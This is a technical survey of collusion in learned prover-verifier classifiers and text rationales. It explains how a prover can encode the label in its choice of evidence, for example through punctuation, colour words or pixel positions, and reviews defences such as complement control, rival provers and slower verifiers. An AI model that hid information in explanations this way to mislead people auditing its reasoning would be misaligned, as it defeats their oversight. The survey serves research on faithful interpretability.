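# Collusion between prover and verifier through the choice of evidence

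## How a choice of evidence can carry the answer

In an interactive proof, one party, the prover, tries to convince another, the verifier, of some claim by sending it messages. In a learned interactive proof, both parties are machine-learning models. The prover reads a whole input (a photograph, a product review, a patient's record) and selects a piece of it as evidence. The verifier sees only that piece and decides which class the input belongs to. Researchers build such pairs mostly because they hope the evidence will explain the decision. Collusion is the failure in which the two models learn a code. The prover works out the class and signals it through its choice of piece, so the verifier can answer correctly even when the piece has nothing to do with the class.

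The idea of a prover and a verifier comes from complexity theory. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, defined interactive proofs for yes-or-no questions. The prover has unlimited computing power, the verifier must run in time polynomial in the length of the input, and both read the same input. They may toss coins and exchange many messages. In the simplest case, the prover sends one message and neither tosses coins. For example, to prove that some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula, the prover sends such an assignment and the verifier plugs it in. Checking the assignment is quick, even though finding it may take enormous effort. Problems with proofs of this kind make up the class NP, and the prover's message is called a certificate.

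A proof system has to meet two conditions, which *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) states using two small error rates, ε_c and ε_s. Completeness means that if the true answer is yes, the honest prover gets the verifier to accept with probability at least 1 − ε_c. Soundness means that if the true answer is no, the verifier rejects with probability at least 1 − ε_s, whatever prover it faces. Because soundness holds for every prover, the verifier need not trust the prover or even know its program, as Goldwasser and colleagues point out.

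The clause excludes, for example, a verifier that accepts whenever the message is the word "yes". This verifier is always right when the prover is honest, but its soundness is zero because a dishonest prover can send "yes" every time. A bare code between the two parties therefore cannot serve as a classical proof.

### What changes when the verifier learns

Nobody knows how to write a program that checks whether a patch of pixels proves that a boat is present. Hammond and Adam-Day consider a similar problem, checking whether code does what an English description specifies. They hypothesise that interactive proofs will scale best to real systems if the verifier can learn the protocol from labelled examples.

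The condition "whatever prover it faces" is easily lost. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard method for text, which trains both models together to lower one loss, the cross-entropy between the true label and the verifier's prediction from the selected words. The verifier meets only one prover, which never tries to mislead it, and adapts to whatever that prover does. Under this loss, the "yes" protocol does as well as a real proof. Hammond and Adam-Day's definition of prover-verifier games excludes this case because it requires the two sides' objectives to conflict somewhere, and models that share one loss have no conflict.

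The verifier also loses its view of the input. A classical verifier can plug the assignment into the formula. A verifier that receives a patch of blue has nothing to check the patch against, except what it has learned from earlier patches. (When the certificate is a written solution, the verifier usually does see the question.)

For classifiers, the classical conditions become shares that one can count on a dataset. Wäldchen (2023), in *Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection*, defines them for one class at a time. Taking "boat" as the class:

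- Completeness is the share of boat pictures for which the helpful prover gets the verifier to answer "boat".
- Soundness is the share of other pictures that contain no certificate the verifier would accept as proof of a boat.
- The precision of a certificate is the number of boat pictures that contain it, divided by the number of all pictures that contain it.

A verifier that chooses among several classes is usually also allowed to abstain. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025), for example, counts an abstention under attack towards soundness, so the verifier fails only when it chooses a wrong label.

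A person reading the evidence cares about precision, which describes the evidence itself, while completeness and soundness describe how the models behave. But precision is hard to measure, because that would require many pictures that share exactly the same patch, for each of a great many patches. Wäldchen judges this to be beyond even the largest datasets. An auditor can easily measure completeness on a test set, and can estimate soundness there by trying to fool the verifier. The practical question is therefore how far good scores on these two measures guarantee high precision.

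### Boats and islands

Completeness alone guarantees nothing. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) illustrates why with pictures of boats and islands. (Merlin is the helpful prover and Arthur is the verifier.) Suppose there are 1,000 pictures of boats and 1,000 of islands, all containing both sea and sky, and the prover may send one patch from each. It sends sea from the boat pictures and sky from the island pictures. The verifier answers "boat" to sea and "island" to sky.

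The verifier classifies all 2,000 images correctly. But only 1,000 of the 2,000 images that contain the sea patch show a boat, so the patch's precision as evidence for a boat is 50 per cent. This is no better than chance, because the two classes are equally common. The sky patch has the same precision as evidence for an island.

Wäldchen and colleagues translate precision into bits. If the certificates have average precision p, they carry on average at least

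H(c) − H_b(p)

bits of information about the class. Here H(c) is the uncertainty about the class before anyone has seen anything, which is one bit for two equal classes, and H_b(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p). At a precision of 0.99 this floor is about 0.92 bits and at 0.9 about 0.53. At 0.5 it is zero. For sea and sky the true figure is zero too, since learning that a picture contains sea is no help when every picture does.

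The verifier still receives the whole bit. The prover recognised the boat, perhaps from good evidence such as its hull, and passed on the result through its choice of patch. A person who took the sea patch for an explanation would conclude that the models tell boats from islands by the water, and would never see the hull.

Other codes would work just as well, such as sky for boats and sea for islands, or any other pair of patches that every picture contains. In the blog post *Interactive Classification 2*, Wäldchen describes a purely cooperative prover as free to use "an arbitrary code", unrelated to the features it used to decide the class. An adversarial prover breaks the sea and sky code by sending the sky from a picture of a boat, but cooperative training includes no such prover.

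### The selection and the values

A certificate carries information both in the values it contains and in the choice of which values to include. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) separates the two formally. Suppose the input is x = [a, b, c] and the prover selects the last two entries. The verifier receives the values [b, c] and the mask [0, 1, 1], which records where they came from. The verifier therefore learns the values of the second and third entries, and also that the prover chose to send those entries.

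Puli and colleagues keep the mask rather than sending only the values, because the same number can mean different things in different places. For example, a heart rate above 110 occurs in healthy patients, while a body temperature of 110°F is almost always fatal. Even without the mask, the verifier could often work out which inputs were selected. Wäldchen and colleagues blank out the unselected pixels of an image or fill them with random values, so the selected pixels stay in their places. In the boat pictures, the verifier can tell which patch it has received by looking at it.

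For the definition, write y for the label, v for a subset of the input's entries, and x_v for the values in that subset. Let E_v be 1 if the prover selects exactly v, and 0 otherwise. The prover's selection rule is encoding if, for some set of messages (v, a) that occurs with positive probability,

y is not independent of E_v, given x_v = a.

Put differently, someone who already knows the selected values can still learn something about the label from the fact that the prover selected them.

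Puli and colleagues illustrate this with a patient who has either bacterial pneumonia or a common cold. A rule selects which evidence to show based on the patient's full record, including lab results, symptoms and vital signs. It shows the patient's height if pneumonia is the more likely diagnosis, and hair colour otherwise. A height of 170 cm is not itself a sign of pneumonia, but anyone who knows the rule can infer the diagnosis from the fact that height was shown. They will be right as often as the best possible predictor with access to the full record.

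The precision of a certificate is P(y | x_v = a), where y is the class the prover offers it for. A verifier that knows the prover's habits can use P(y | x_v = a, E_v = 1) instead. Under the definition, a rule encodes exactly when these two probabilities differ. For the sea patch, they are 50 and 100 per cent.

Puli and colleagues prove a lemma that gives an equivalent statement, splitting the dependence into two requirements. The selected values must leave some doubt about whether the prover would have selected that subset, and the label must be distributed differently depending on whether the prover selected it. A prover that sends the sea from every picture fails the first requirement. One that tosses a coin to choose between sea and sky meets the first but fails the second, because the coin has no connection with the label. So neither rule encodes, and neither helps to tell boats from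 islands.

So far the selected values have all been irrelevant. They need not be. Puli and colleagues give a small example with three binary inputs, each a fair coin toss: the label equals x1 if x3 is 1, and equals x2 if x3 is 0. They call x3 a control-flow input, since it determines which of the others decides the label. The prover looks at x3 and sends whichever of x1 and x2 is in force. These are the four cases with x1 = 0:

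| x1 | x2 | x3 | Label | Prover sends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | x2 = 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | x1 = 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | x2 = 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | x1 = 0 |

The value that the prover sends always equals the label, so the verifier can reach 100 per cent accuracy just by repeating it. But the certificate "x1 = 0" has a precision of 75 per cent, because it leaves a one-in-four chance that the label is 1. That chance is ruled out only once one knows that the prover chose to send x1. The extra 25 points of accuracy come from x3, which the prover read but did not show. This fault is milder than the one in the sea and sky example, but harder to spot by looking at the evidence, because what the prover sends does bear on the label.

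### How much a selection can carry

If the prover must send exactly k of the d parts of an input, it has (d choose k) selections to pick from. A choice among N candidates conveys at most log₂ N bits, so eight options give three. The selection can therefore carry up to

log₂ (d choose k) bits,

in addition to anything the values carry.

| Parts to choose from | Parts sent | Possible selections | Bits, at most |
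| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 (sea and sky) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 14 (columns of a census table) | 7 | 3,432 | 11.7 |
| 784 (pixels of a 28 × 28 image) | 1 | 784 | 9.6 |
| 64 | 4 | 635,376 | 19.3 |

A two-class label takes one bit to encode, and a ten-class label takes at most 3.3 bits. Every row of the table has enough possible selections to encode a two-class label, and every row except the top one has enough for a ten-class label. If the prover may also send fewer than k parts, the number of possible selections increases. For example, choosing up to seven of the 14 census columns allows 9,908 selections, or 13.3 bits.

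Designers usually keep k small so that people can take in the evidence, but even a small amount of evidence can still hold a code. By the formula, a single black-or-white pixel can carry at most one bit through its value and up to 9.6 bits through its position. Reducing k limits the information in the values much more than the information in the selection.

Radio engineers use the same channel on purpose in index modulation. A transmitter switches on only some of its antennas, and the choice of antennas carries part of the message. In *Integrated Communication and Computing with Index Modulation* (2026), the data rate is the sum of "index bits", which are log₂ (M choose k) rounded down for k active antennas out of M, and "symbol bits" for what those antennas transmit. Statisticians also have to account for this channel. *Towards Faithful Data Selection* (2026) is about learning from a chosen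 subset of training examples. One of its proofs has to account for the indices of the chosen examples, because a selector that sees all the labels could use the indices to pass on labels it left out.

The formula gives only an upper bound on how much a prover can signal through its choice of evidence. A prover cannot signal a label that it has not worked out, and the formula does not predict whether training will produce a code. It also does not cover certificates that the prover writes itself, such as worked solutions. In that case the candidates are all the texts the prover could write, which leaves far more room for signalling.

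### Encoding, collusion and intent

Encoding is a fact about a selection rule and a dataset. The definition by Puli and colleagues does not mention a verifier, and a prover can encode when no verifier exists. Collusion requires in addition a verifier that has learned to read the code. The radio case makes the difference concrete. With 4 active positions out of 64, *Single-Carrier Index Modulation for IoT Uplink* (2019) counts 19 whole bits, and the receiver needs the matching rule for turning 524,288 patterns back into bits. Without the rule it can see which positions are active and still not recover the message. In the same way, a verifier that has only ever seen randomly chosen patches can do no better than guess when it receives the sea. The prover encodes just as much as before, and accuracy is 50 per cent. (Some tests for encoding exploit this by bringing in a separately trained verifier.)

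Puli and colleagues found encoding in the language model Llama 3, which had no partner. They gave it invented reviews with one adjective for the writer's day and one for a film, followed by a closing sentence that either left the adjectives as they were or swapped them. They asked for the sentiment about the film and told the model to select all the words it had based its answer on. On more than 70 per cent of the reviews, Llama 3 selected the adjective that applied to the film but left out the closing sentence, which determined which adjective that was. This is the same pattern as in the three-input example, but here it occurred despite an explicit instruction.

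Gradient descent on a shared loss can lead a prover and verifier to collude without anyone's malice, as Liu and colleagues explain. Suppose that an untrained prover happens to send the sea from 55 per cent of boat pictures and from 45 per cent of island pictures (the figures are only for illustration). Of the sea patches that reach the verifier, 55 per cent then come from boats, even though sea is independent of the label in the pictures themselves. The verifier can lower its loss a little by leaning towards "boat" when it sees sea. Once it does, the prover can lower the loss too, by sending the sea from boats more often, and each update strengthens the next. The word "collusion" ordinarily implies a plot, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes it as secretive cooperation at the expense of others, with the caveat that it may be hard to ascribe any intent to collude to simpler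 AI systems. Wäldchen does analyse a deliberately malicious pair in the 2023 paper, as something an auditor might face.

Liu and colleagues support this with an experiment on beer reviews, where the label is the reviewer's opinion of the aroma. They removed accuracy from the prover's objective and trained it only to select about 10 per cent of each text, in effect at random. A verifier trained on these selections reached about 95 per cent accuracy on its training data. A different verifier, trained on full reviews, reached only about 58 per cent on the same selections, so they contained little real sentiment. The first verifier did not generalise well to the validation set, however, and much of its 95 per cent is probably overfitting. The experiment is good evidence that a verifier will learn accidental patterns in the text it receives, but much weaker evidence that those patterns develop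 into a code that works on new inputs.

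## Text rationales that signal the label with punctuation or colour words

The beer reviews belong to a line of research on text that Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola began with *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (2016). They wanted a classifier that shows which words its answer depends on. The prover, called the generator in this field, reads the whole review and assigns each word a probability of selection. It then selects each word at random with that probability and blanks out the rest. The verifier, or predictor, guesses the label from the selected words. These words are the certificate, usually called a rationale.

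The prover isn't given the right words, so it can learn only from the verifier's loss. Because the yes-or-no draw that selects each word has no gradient, Lei and colleagues trained the prover with REINFORCE, a trial-and-error method that makes a selection more likely in future if it led to a low loss. They kept the certificate readable by penalising the number of selected words and the number of separate pieces.

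This design is attractive because it guarantees that an unselected word cannot contribute to the prediction, a property later authors call "certification of exclusion". But an unselected word can still change which other words the prover selects, as x3 did in the three-input example.

### Colour words

Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019) called this failure "degeneration" in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*. In their toy example, the prover sends the first word of every text in class 0 and the last word of every text in class 1. The verifier is always right, and a one-word certificate satisfies any limit on length. They argue that any pair trained only for shared accuracy can degenerate in this way if the prover is strong enough to guess the label itself.

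To look for the failure in practice, they trained the model of Lei and colleagues on sentences about the appearance of beer. They penalised certificates with more than three pieces or more than 20 per cent of the words. One positive review praises a dark beer for its huge tan head and the thick lacing on the glass, but the prover sent only "dark-brown/black color". For a negative review of a beer that looked like swamp water, it sent "yellow", "really cloudy lots" and "no" twice.

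Yu and colleagues suspect that the prover used colour words as a code for the label. Most of these reviews start with the beer's colour, so the prover can send the verifier some colours from positive reviews and others from negative ones. The verifier reached 76.4 per cent accuracy, against 82.3 per cent for a model that read the full text. Yu and colleagues take the gap as a sign that the code did not generalise well to new reviews.

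This is plausible, but they did not measure the code. Drinkers may prefer some colours, in which case a colour word is weak but genuine evidence. The definition of encoding suggests comparing how often reviews containing "yellow" are negative with how often they are negative when the prover selected "yellow". The accuracy gap is not conclusive either, because a short certificate can lose accuracy for reasons other than encoding. There is some support from a modified version of the model, described below, which sent "huge tan" and "thick lacing" from the same positive review and reached 80.4 per cent. This suggests that the original prover and verifier used worse evidence than was available.

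### Telling the prover the label

Among other changes, Yu and colleagues tried to raise accuracy by training an ordinary classifier on the full texts and giving its predicted label to the prover as an extra input. A prover that has to justify the label "negative" can then select the negative phrases directly.

A prover that receives the label as an input can also form a code more easily. The original prover had to learn from the verifier's noisy feedback both how to work out the class and how to turn it into a selection. The new prover only has to learn a selection rule, such as "full stop for positive, comma for negative", and can ignore the rest of the text.

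On full beer reviews, with about 10 per cent of the words selected, the extra input raised accuracy from 82.1 to 87.1 per cent, almost the 87.6 per cent that a model gets from the whole text. The evidence got worse, however, as the share of selected words that fell in passages annotators had marked as being about appearance dropped from 86.1 to 68.4 per cent. Even this measure overstates the quality of the evidence, because the annotators labelled whole sentences by topic. A code made of colour words would therefore score close to 100 per cent.

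Yu and colleagues offer the full stop and comma as an illustration, not as a pattern they counted. Storek, Subbiah and McKeown (2023), in *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection*, later describe it as a finding of the 2019 experiments. The one label-aware certificate that Yu and colleagues print includes a full stop, but it comes from a negative review. Their aggregate figures are better evidence for a code.

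### A third model reads the unselected words

If the prover sends a comma, the words that really reveal the label must still be in the part it left out. Yu and colleagues turn this observation into a defence, which they call complement control. A third model, the complement predictor, reads the unselected words. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The prover splits the review into selected words R and unselected words Rᶜ.
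2. The verifier learns to predict the label from R, with loss L_p.
3. The complement predictor learns to predict the same label from Rᶜ, with loss L_c.
4. The prover learns to keep L_p low and to keep L_c above it by a margin h.

The prover's full loss is

L_p + λ_g · max(L_p − L_c + h, 0) + λ_s · L_s + λ_k · L_k.

Here L_s penalises selecting more than a set number of words, L_k penalises breaking them into too many pieces, and each λ is a weight. Suppose that h is 0.4 and the prover sends only punctuation. Both models can then predict the label well, so L_p and L_c might both be 0.1, and the second term is 0.4. If the prover moves the telling phrases into the certificate, L_c might rise to 0.6, and the term falls to zero. (In practice, Yu and colleagues replace the losses L_p and L_c with accuracies, which keeps the reward for REINFORCE within bounds.)

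The complement predictor can also detect codes based on position. Rᶜ has blanks exactly where R has words, so any information the verifier can get from the pattern of selection is also available to the complement predictor.

Yu and colleagues tested the defence on reviews cut down to the sentences about appearance. The certificates averaged eight words. A model given all the text scored 87.1 per cent, and one given none scored 51.3 per cent.

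| Prover | Accuracy from selected words | Accuracy from unselected words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random selection | 74.3 | 83.1 |
| Lei and colleagues | 81.4 | 74.6 |
| The same, with complement control | 82.9 | 73.2 |
| Label-aware | 87.0 | 85.8 |
| Label-aware, with complement control | 85.3 | 73.6 |

Without complement control, the label-aware prover's certificates predicted the label nearly as well as the full text did, but so did the remaining text. Removing the eight words the prover chose reduced prediction from the remaining text less than removing eight random words did (to 85.8 per cent rather than 83.1). Some of that 85.8 per cent may come from the blanks rather than from leftover sentiment, which would also suggest a code. Complement control lowered the figure to 73.6 per cent but also reduced accuracy by 1.7 points.

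A complement accuracy of 73.6 per cent is still far above chance, so much evidence stayed outside the certificate. Yu and colleagues also showed the unselected words to two people and asked them to guess the sentiment. They were right 63.5 per cent of the time with the words the original prover left out, and 58.0 per cent with those the controlled label-aware prover left out. They did not see the words left out by the uncontrolled label-aware prover, which would have been the most interesting case.

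The defence works less well when a text repeats its evidence. In a task that involved matching similar questions from a forum about the Ubuntu operating system, the controlled label-aware prover selected 20 per cent of the words. The selected words gave a ranking score of 48.6 and the unselected words 48.4. Yu and colleagues blame this partly on their training schedule and partly on the questions containing more informative words than the certificate could hold.

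They also prove that a certificate minimises the full loss if it is short, is sufficient to predict the label, and leaves out too little information to predict the label equally well. But "sufficient" here includes whatever the verifier can infer from the selection. Nothing in the loss requires the selected words to support the label by themselves, and in one counterexample the complement predictor fails to rule out uninformative evidence.

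### A rival prover that selects from the other class

The same four researchers also tried a different kind of opponent. In Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization*, each class has its own game. Take the class "negative". A helpful prover selects words from negative reviews, and a rival prover selects words from positive ones. The verifier receives a certificate and estimates the probability d that it came from a negative review. It minimises

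−P(neg) · E[log d(helpful certificate)] − P(pos) · E[log(1 − d(rival certificate))].

Training rewards both provers for raising d. The rival therefore tries to pass off a positive review as negative, as an adversarial prover would in a classical proof system. A second game of the same kind covers the class "positive".

Chang and colleagues use punctuation to explain the benefit of adding a rival. Without one, the prover could send a comma for class 0 and a full stop for class 1, and the verifier would always be right. But texts in both classes contain commas, so once the verifier treats a comma as a sign of class 0, the rival can send commas from class 1 texts, and the comma stops being useful.

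They make this precise for a simplified text, treated as a bag of words that occur independently of each other within each class. A prover cannot select a word more often than it occurs. If the helpful prover selects word i from a share f_i of the negative reviews, and the word occurs in a share q_i of the positive reviews, the rival's best response is to select it at the rate

min(f_i, q_i).

For example, suppose that commas occur in 95 per cent of the reviews in each class. If the helpful prover sends a comma from 90 per cent of negative reviews, the rival can send one equally often from positive reviews, and the verifier can do no better than chance. Now suppose that "stale" occurs in 20 per cent of negative reviews and 2 per cent of positive ones. The helpful prover can send it ten times as often as the rival can. If the classes are equally common, a verifier that answers "negative" when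 it receives "stale" is right ten times out of eleven. The helpful prover therefore does best with words that are much more common in its own class. The same argument applies to colour words, as long as a colour is about as common in positive reviews as in negative ones.

The proof requires every player to have reached its best strategy, and assumes that the provers select each word independently of the others. Neither condition holds for real networks and sentences. Later papers score certificates by F1, which combines the share of selected words that annotators marked with the share of marked words that the prover selected. The measured benefit was mixed. With about a tenth of the words selected, the class-wise game had a higher F1 than the plain pair for appearance (59.9 against 56.2) and palate (50.9 against 47.5), but a lower one for aroma (40.1 against 57.3).

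### Changing how the two models learn

Several later defences do not use an opponent. In *FR*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022) start with a negative review of a beer's aroma that complains of stale cereal grains. The plain prover-verifier pair classifies the review correctly using only a hyphen. Liu, Wang and colleagues blame the feedback loop that made the sea patch stand for boats, and in particular a verifier that learns too fast from an untrained prover.

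Their remedy is to let the two models share an encoder, the part of a network that turns words into lists of numbers. The prover and the verifier each add only a small layer on top. The encoder has to process full reviews to select words, so it is harder for the verifier to specialise in hyphens.

Liu and colleagues offer a proof that a verifier of this kind gives the same answer to all uninformative certificates. They acknowledge that it covers only models that have fitted the data perfectly. The proof also has a gap. They infer from two equal predictions that the prover made the same selection both times, but a verifier can give the same answer to many different selections.

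Their experiment is more convincing, because they planted a code on purpose. They first trained the prover to select the first word of a review if the label was positive and to leave it out otherwise. Then they trained the prover together with a fresh verifier, on reviews of palate. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Decoupled Rationalization with Asymmetric Learning Rates*, repeated the test with a defence of their own, which slows down the verifier. Each cell gives accuracy, then F1 against the human annotations:

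| Accuracy of the planted code | Plain pair | Shared encoder | Slower verifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About 67% | 83.9 / 42.7 | 81.5 / 63.4 | 81.9 / 61.0 |
| About 71% | 84.1 / 10.8 | 88.3 / 58.1 | 84.2 / 62.6 |
| About 75% | 87.6 / 8.8 | 84.8 / 51.0 | 81.8 / 59.7 |

The plain pair had its highest accuracy with the strongest code, but also its worst evidence. The code was only about 75 per cent accurate at the start and the pair ended at 87.6 per cent, so joint training seems to have improved the code instead of removing it. This shows that a pair can keep a code once it has one, but not that such codes arise by themselves. The plain pair's F1 was 65.5 without a planted code, and both defences recovered most of the F1 lost when one was planted.

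F1 can miss this collusion on these beer reviews, though, because the annotated palate reviews include 785 positive and only 20 negative ones. A prover could send the verifier real evidence for positive reviews and a hyphen for negative ones while barely lowering F1. The annotated hotel reviews that these papers also use are a better test because they are split almost evenly.

The slower verifier's learning rate is the prover's learning rate multiplied by the share of words selected. If the prover selects an eighth of the words, the verifier learns at an eighth of the prover's rate.

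To explain why this should help, Liu and colleagues use the verifier's Lipschitz constant L, which is the largest change in its output per unit of change in its input. Take one positive and one negative review, with certificates Z₊ and Z₋ and prediction errors ε₊ and ε₋. The distance between the certificates must satisfy

d(Z₊, Z₋) ≥ (1 − ε₊ − ε₋) / L.

A verifier with Lipschitz constant L = 20 can separate two certificates that are only 0.04 apart, with an error of 0.1 on each. If L is 2, the certificates must be at least 0.4 apart. A smooth verifier can therefore be accurate only if the prover sends it substantially different certificates. On hotel reviews, Liu and colleagues found that randomly selected words from positive and negative reviews were much closer together than the words annotators had marked. They also found that verifiers that learned more slowly had much smaller values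 of L.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that certificates far apart are informative. A comma and a full stop may be close together, but "yellow" and "dark brown" differ in meaning, so the argument gives less protection against a colour code than against punctuation.

Slowing the verifier greatly improved results with large pretrained networks. When Liu and colleagues replaced their small recurrent networks with BERT, a pretrained language model, F1 on beer appearance fell from 72.3 to 14.7 for the plain pair and from 82.8 to 29.8 for the pair with a shared encoder. With BERT and the slower verifier, F1 was 85.0. Collusion would explain the drops, because a stronger prover can work out the label more easily and learn more about the verifier's quirks. But Liu and colleagues refer to unknown obstacles to training such models in this setting.

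Storek and colleagues instead alter the certificate before it reaches the verifier. During training, they replace some of the selected words with random words from the vocabulary. Replacement is more likely for words with a low TF-IDF score, such as those that occur in most documents, so a comma is more likely to be replaced than "lacing". This makes the prover's commas a less reliable signal, and the verifier is less likely to learn to associate them with a label. However, the method does not change the pattern of blanks, so a code based on whether the prover selected the first word would be unaffected.

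They report relative gains in F1 of up to 21 per cent, partly on a new benchmark of film reviews that they built because the website BeerAdvocate had asked for its data to be withdrawn. Other researchers kept using the beer reviews and found less consistent benefits. In their 2025 paper, Liu and colleagues found that with a tenth of the words selected, noise injection raised F1 for appearance from 48.8 to 56.2 but lowered it for palate from 58.7 to 46.2.

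### An attacker that looks for the code

Earlier work had mostly looked for the source of the correlations in the data. Reviewers who like a beer's taste also tend to like its appearance, for example, so a prover may cite the taste as evidence about the appearance. In the 2025 paper, Liu and colleagues argue that the prover can also create correlations through its feedback loop with the verifier, even in reviews that contain none. They used reviews from which Lei and colleagues had already removed such links. Their example, which they say they cherry-picked, is a positive review from which the prover selected only a full stop.

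Their experiment with randomly selected words did not show which patterns a fully trained pair relies on. To find these patterns, they add an attacker, another adversarial prover that selects words from a review to make the verifier give the wrong label. If the verifier has learned to read a full stop as "positive", the attacker only has to select a full stop from a negative review. But it will often find no real praise to select there if the verifier relies on that instead.

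The attacker's selections also serve as training data for a defence. The verifier keeps learning to predict the right label from the helpful prover's certificates, and it learns to answer 50/50 on whatever the attacker selects. Attacker and verifier updates alternate, so the attacker keeps looking for new weaknesses.

An obvious worry is that many reviews contain both praise and complaints. The attacker might select real praise from a negative review, and the verifier would then learn to treat praise as meaningless. Liu and colleagues calculate how far this can go. Let P₁ be the share of positive reviews from which the helpful prover sends a given phrase, and P₂ the share of negative reviews from which the attacker sends it. The verifier's confidence that the phrase means "positive" settles at

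1 − P₂ / (2P₁ + 2P₂).

As long as P₂ is no larger than P₁, this is at least 0.75, so the verifier still gives the right answer.

The same formula shows that the defence does not rule out a punctuation code. Suppose that the helpful prover sends a full stop from every positive review and the attacker sends one from every negative review. Both shares are then 1, and the verifier still reads a full stop as "positive" with a confidence of 0.75, which gives the helpful prover a loss of about 0.29. For a phrase that the attacker can send only a tenth as often as the helpful prover, the confidence is about 0.95 and the loss about 0.05. Training should therefore favour real evidence where it exists.

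Against an ordinary pair, the attacker succeeded on a large share of reviews. With the defence, its success rate was about 50 per cent, as expected from a verifier that guesses. The high rate without the defence is consistent with a learned code but does not prove one, because an attacker can also succeed by selecting real praise or complaints from mixed reviews. The fall to 50 per cent is partly to be expected, because the verifier was trained against that same attacker.

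The match with human annotations, measured by F1, is independent evidence. F1 rose by between 0.9 and 9.0 points in all nine beer settings that Liu and colleagues tested. On hotel reviews about service, it rose from 33.5 to 47.1 while accuracy fell from 97.5 to 97.0 per cent, so the improvement did not show up in accuracy. On hotel cleanliness, F1 rose only from 31.6 to 36.4. All the text results come from a single random seed. On two sets of graphs, where they averaged five seeds, the plain pair gained 3.6 and 1.4 points, which is within about one standard deviation.

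### A verifier that never trains on certificates

All these defences still let the verifier learn from the prover's selections. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2025) avoids this by training one network both to classify full texts and to score how strongly each word supports each class. To train the scores, the method fades out the low-scoring words and checks that the classifier still predicts the class. It also fades out the high-scoring words and checks that the predicted probability of the class drops. These checks update only the scores, so the classifier gets no direct training in answering from the altered texts or reading a code in them, although classification and scoring share most of the network.

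The original design was attractive because it guaranteed that an unselected word could not affect the prediction directly. This method loses that guarantee because the classifier's actual prediction uses the whole text.

Brinner and Zarrieß compared their method with several older ones on film reviews and on abstracts of papers about invasive species. The scores measure how well each method's ranking of words agrees with human annotations, with 1 as a perfect match:

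| Method | Abstracts | Film reviews |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random ranking | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Plain pair | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| Complement control | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Class-wise game | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Noise injection | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| Brinner and Zarrieß | 0.45 | 0.57 |

On film reviews, the plain pair did better than all three older defences, but on the abstracts none of them did much better than random. Collusion may not be the reason, since the dataset has fewer than a thousand abstracts, some abstracts belong to several classes, and most of the older methods produce only one certificate per text. Brinner and Zarrieß did not test the shared encoder, the slower verifier or the attacker.

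## Digits classified at 96 per cent from one pixel

For data other than text, the two-model design is called amortized feature attribution. A feature is one entry of the input, such as a pixel or a lab result, and an attribution is a list of the features that matter most to a prediction. Older methods such as LIME and Kernel SHAP compute the attribution afresh for every input by running the classifier on thousands of altered copies. An amortized method instead trains a single network on many inputs. This takes a lot of computation at the start, but the network can then pick out the important features of any new input in one pass.

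*Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) introduced a method of this kind called L2X. L2X is meant to explain an existing classifier, so it is trained on that classifier's outputs instead of the true labels. The network that picks the features is a prover and, as with text rationales, it learns from a verifier that sees only the features it selected.

### One objective for both networks

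Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, put several such methods into a common form. For an input x with label y, the prover draws a selection s. Write x_s for the input with everything outside s hidden. Training adjusts both networks to maximise the average of

log q(y | x_s) − λ · R(s),

where q(y | x_s) is the probability that the verifier gives to the correct label, R(s) is a penalty that grows with the size of the selection, and λ is a weight.

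L2X replaces the penalty with a fixed limit of k features. The prover scores every feature, makes k draws with probabilities proportional to the scores, and drops any duplicates. Features that were not drawn are set to zero. Instead of using REINFORCE, L2X trains on a smooth approximation of the draws, so that the gradient of the verifier's error can be passed back to the prover.

A year later, Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar (2019) proposed *INVASE*, which lets the number of selected features vary from one input to the next. The prover tosses a weighted coin to decide whether to select each feature, and R(s) is the number selected. A third network predicts the label from the full input, and the prover's reward depends on how close the verifier comes to that baseline.

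The first tests of L2X looked reassuring. Chen and colleagues trained a classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 8s and let the prover send four of the 49 patches in each image. The original classifier, which had never trained with the prover, gave the same answer from those patches as from the full image 95.8 per cent of the time. In a second test, people who read only ten words from each of 500 film reviews agreed with the classifier about the sentiment for 84.4 per cent of the reviews, compared with 83.3 per cent for people who read the whole review.

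Neither the original classifier nor the people had learned a code from the prover, so these results are evidence that the certificates contained something relevant, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Hidden pixels are set to zero, which is also the value of the black background, so an 8 with its left side hidden looks a lot like a 3. A prover that has worked out that a review is negative can also pick its ten most negative words, which would persuade people whether or not those words were typical of the review.

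### Why the best strategy sends at most one feature

Chen and colleagues wanted the prover to find the features that are most informative about the label. They claimed to prove that the best prover sends, for each input, the subset of features that makes the label most predictable. Karner (2026), in *Information Theory for Personalised Explainable AI*, found an error in the proof. One step treats the probability of the selected values as the probability of the whole certificate, but the certificate also reveals which features the prover selected.

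Karner's counterexample has two inputs, each −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the label is their product. Neither input alone helps predict the label, so under the theorem as stated, a certificate with one input is useless. But the prover can send the first input when the label is 1 and the second when it is −1. The verifier can then always tell the label from which input it receives, as in the sea and sky example.

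*Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that the information-theoretic reading of L2X holds only if the verifier's output equals the true probability of the label given the selected values. Training the verifier alongside the prover doesn't drive its output to that probability, because the verifier can lower its loss further by predicting the label partly from which values were selected.

Jethani and colleagues prove that the best possible prover-verifier pair selects at most one feature from any input if the input fully determines the label, there are no more classes than features, and the penalty increases with every feature selected.

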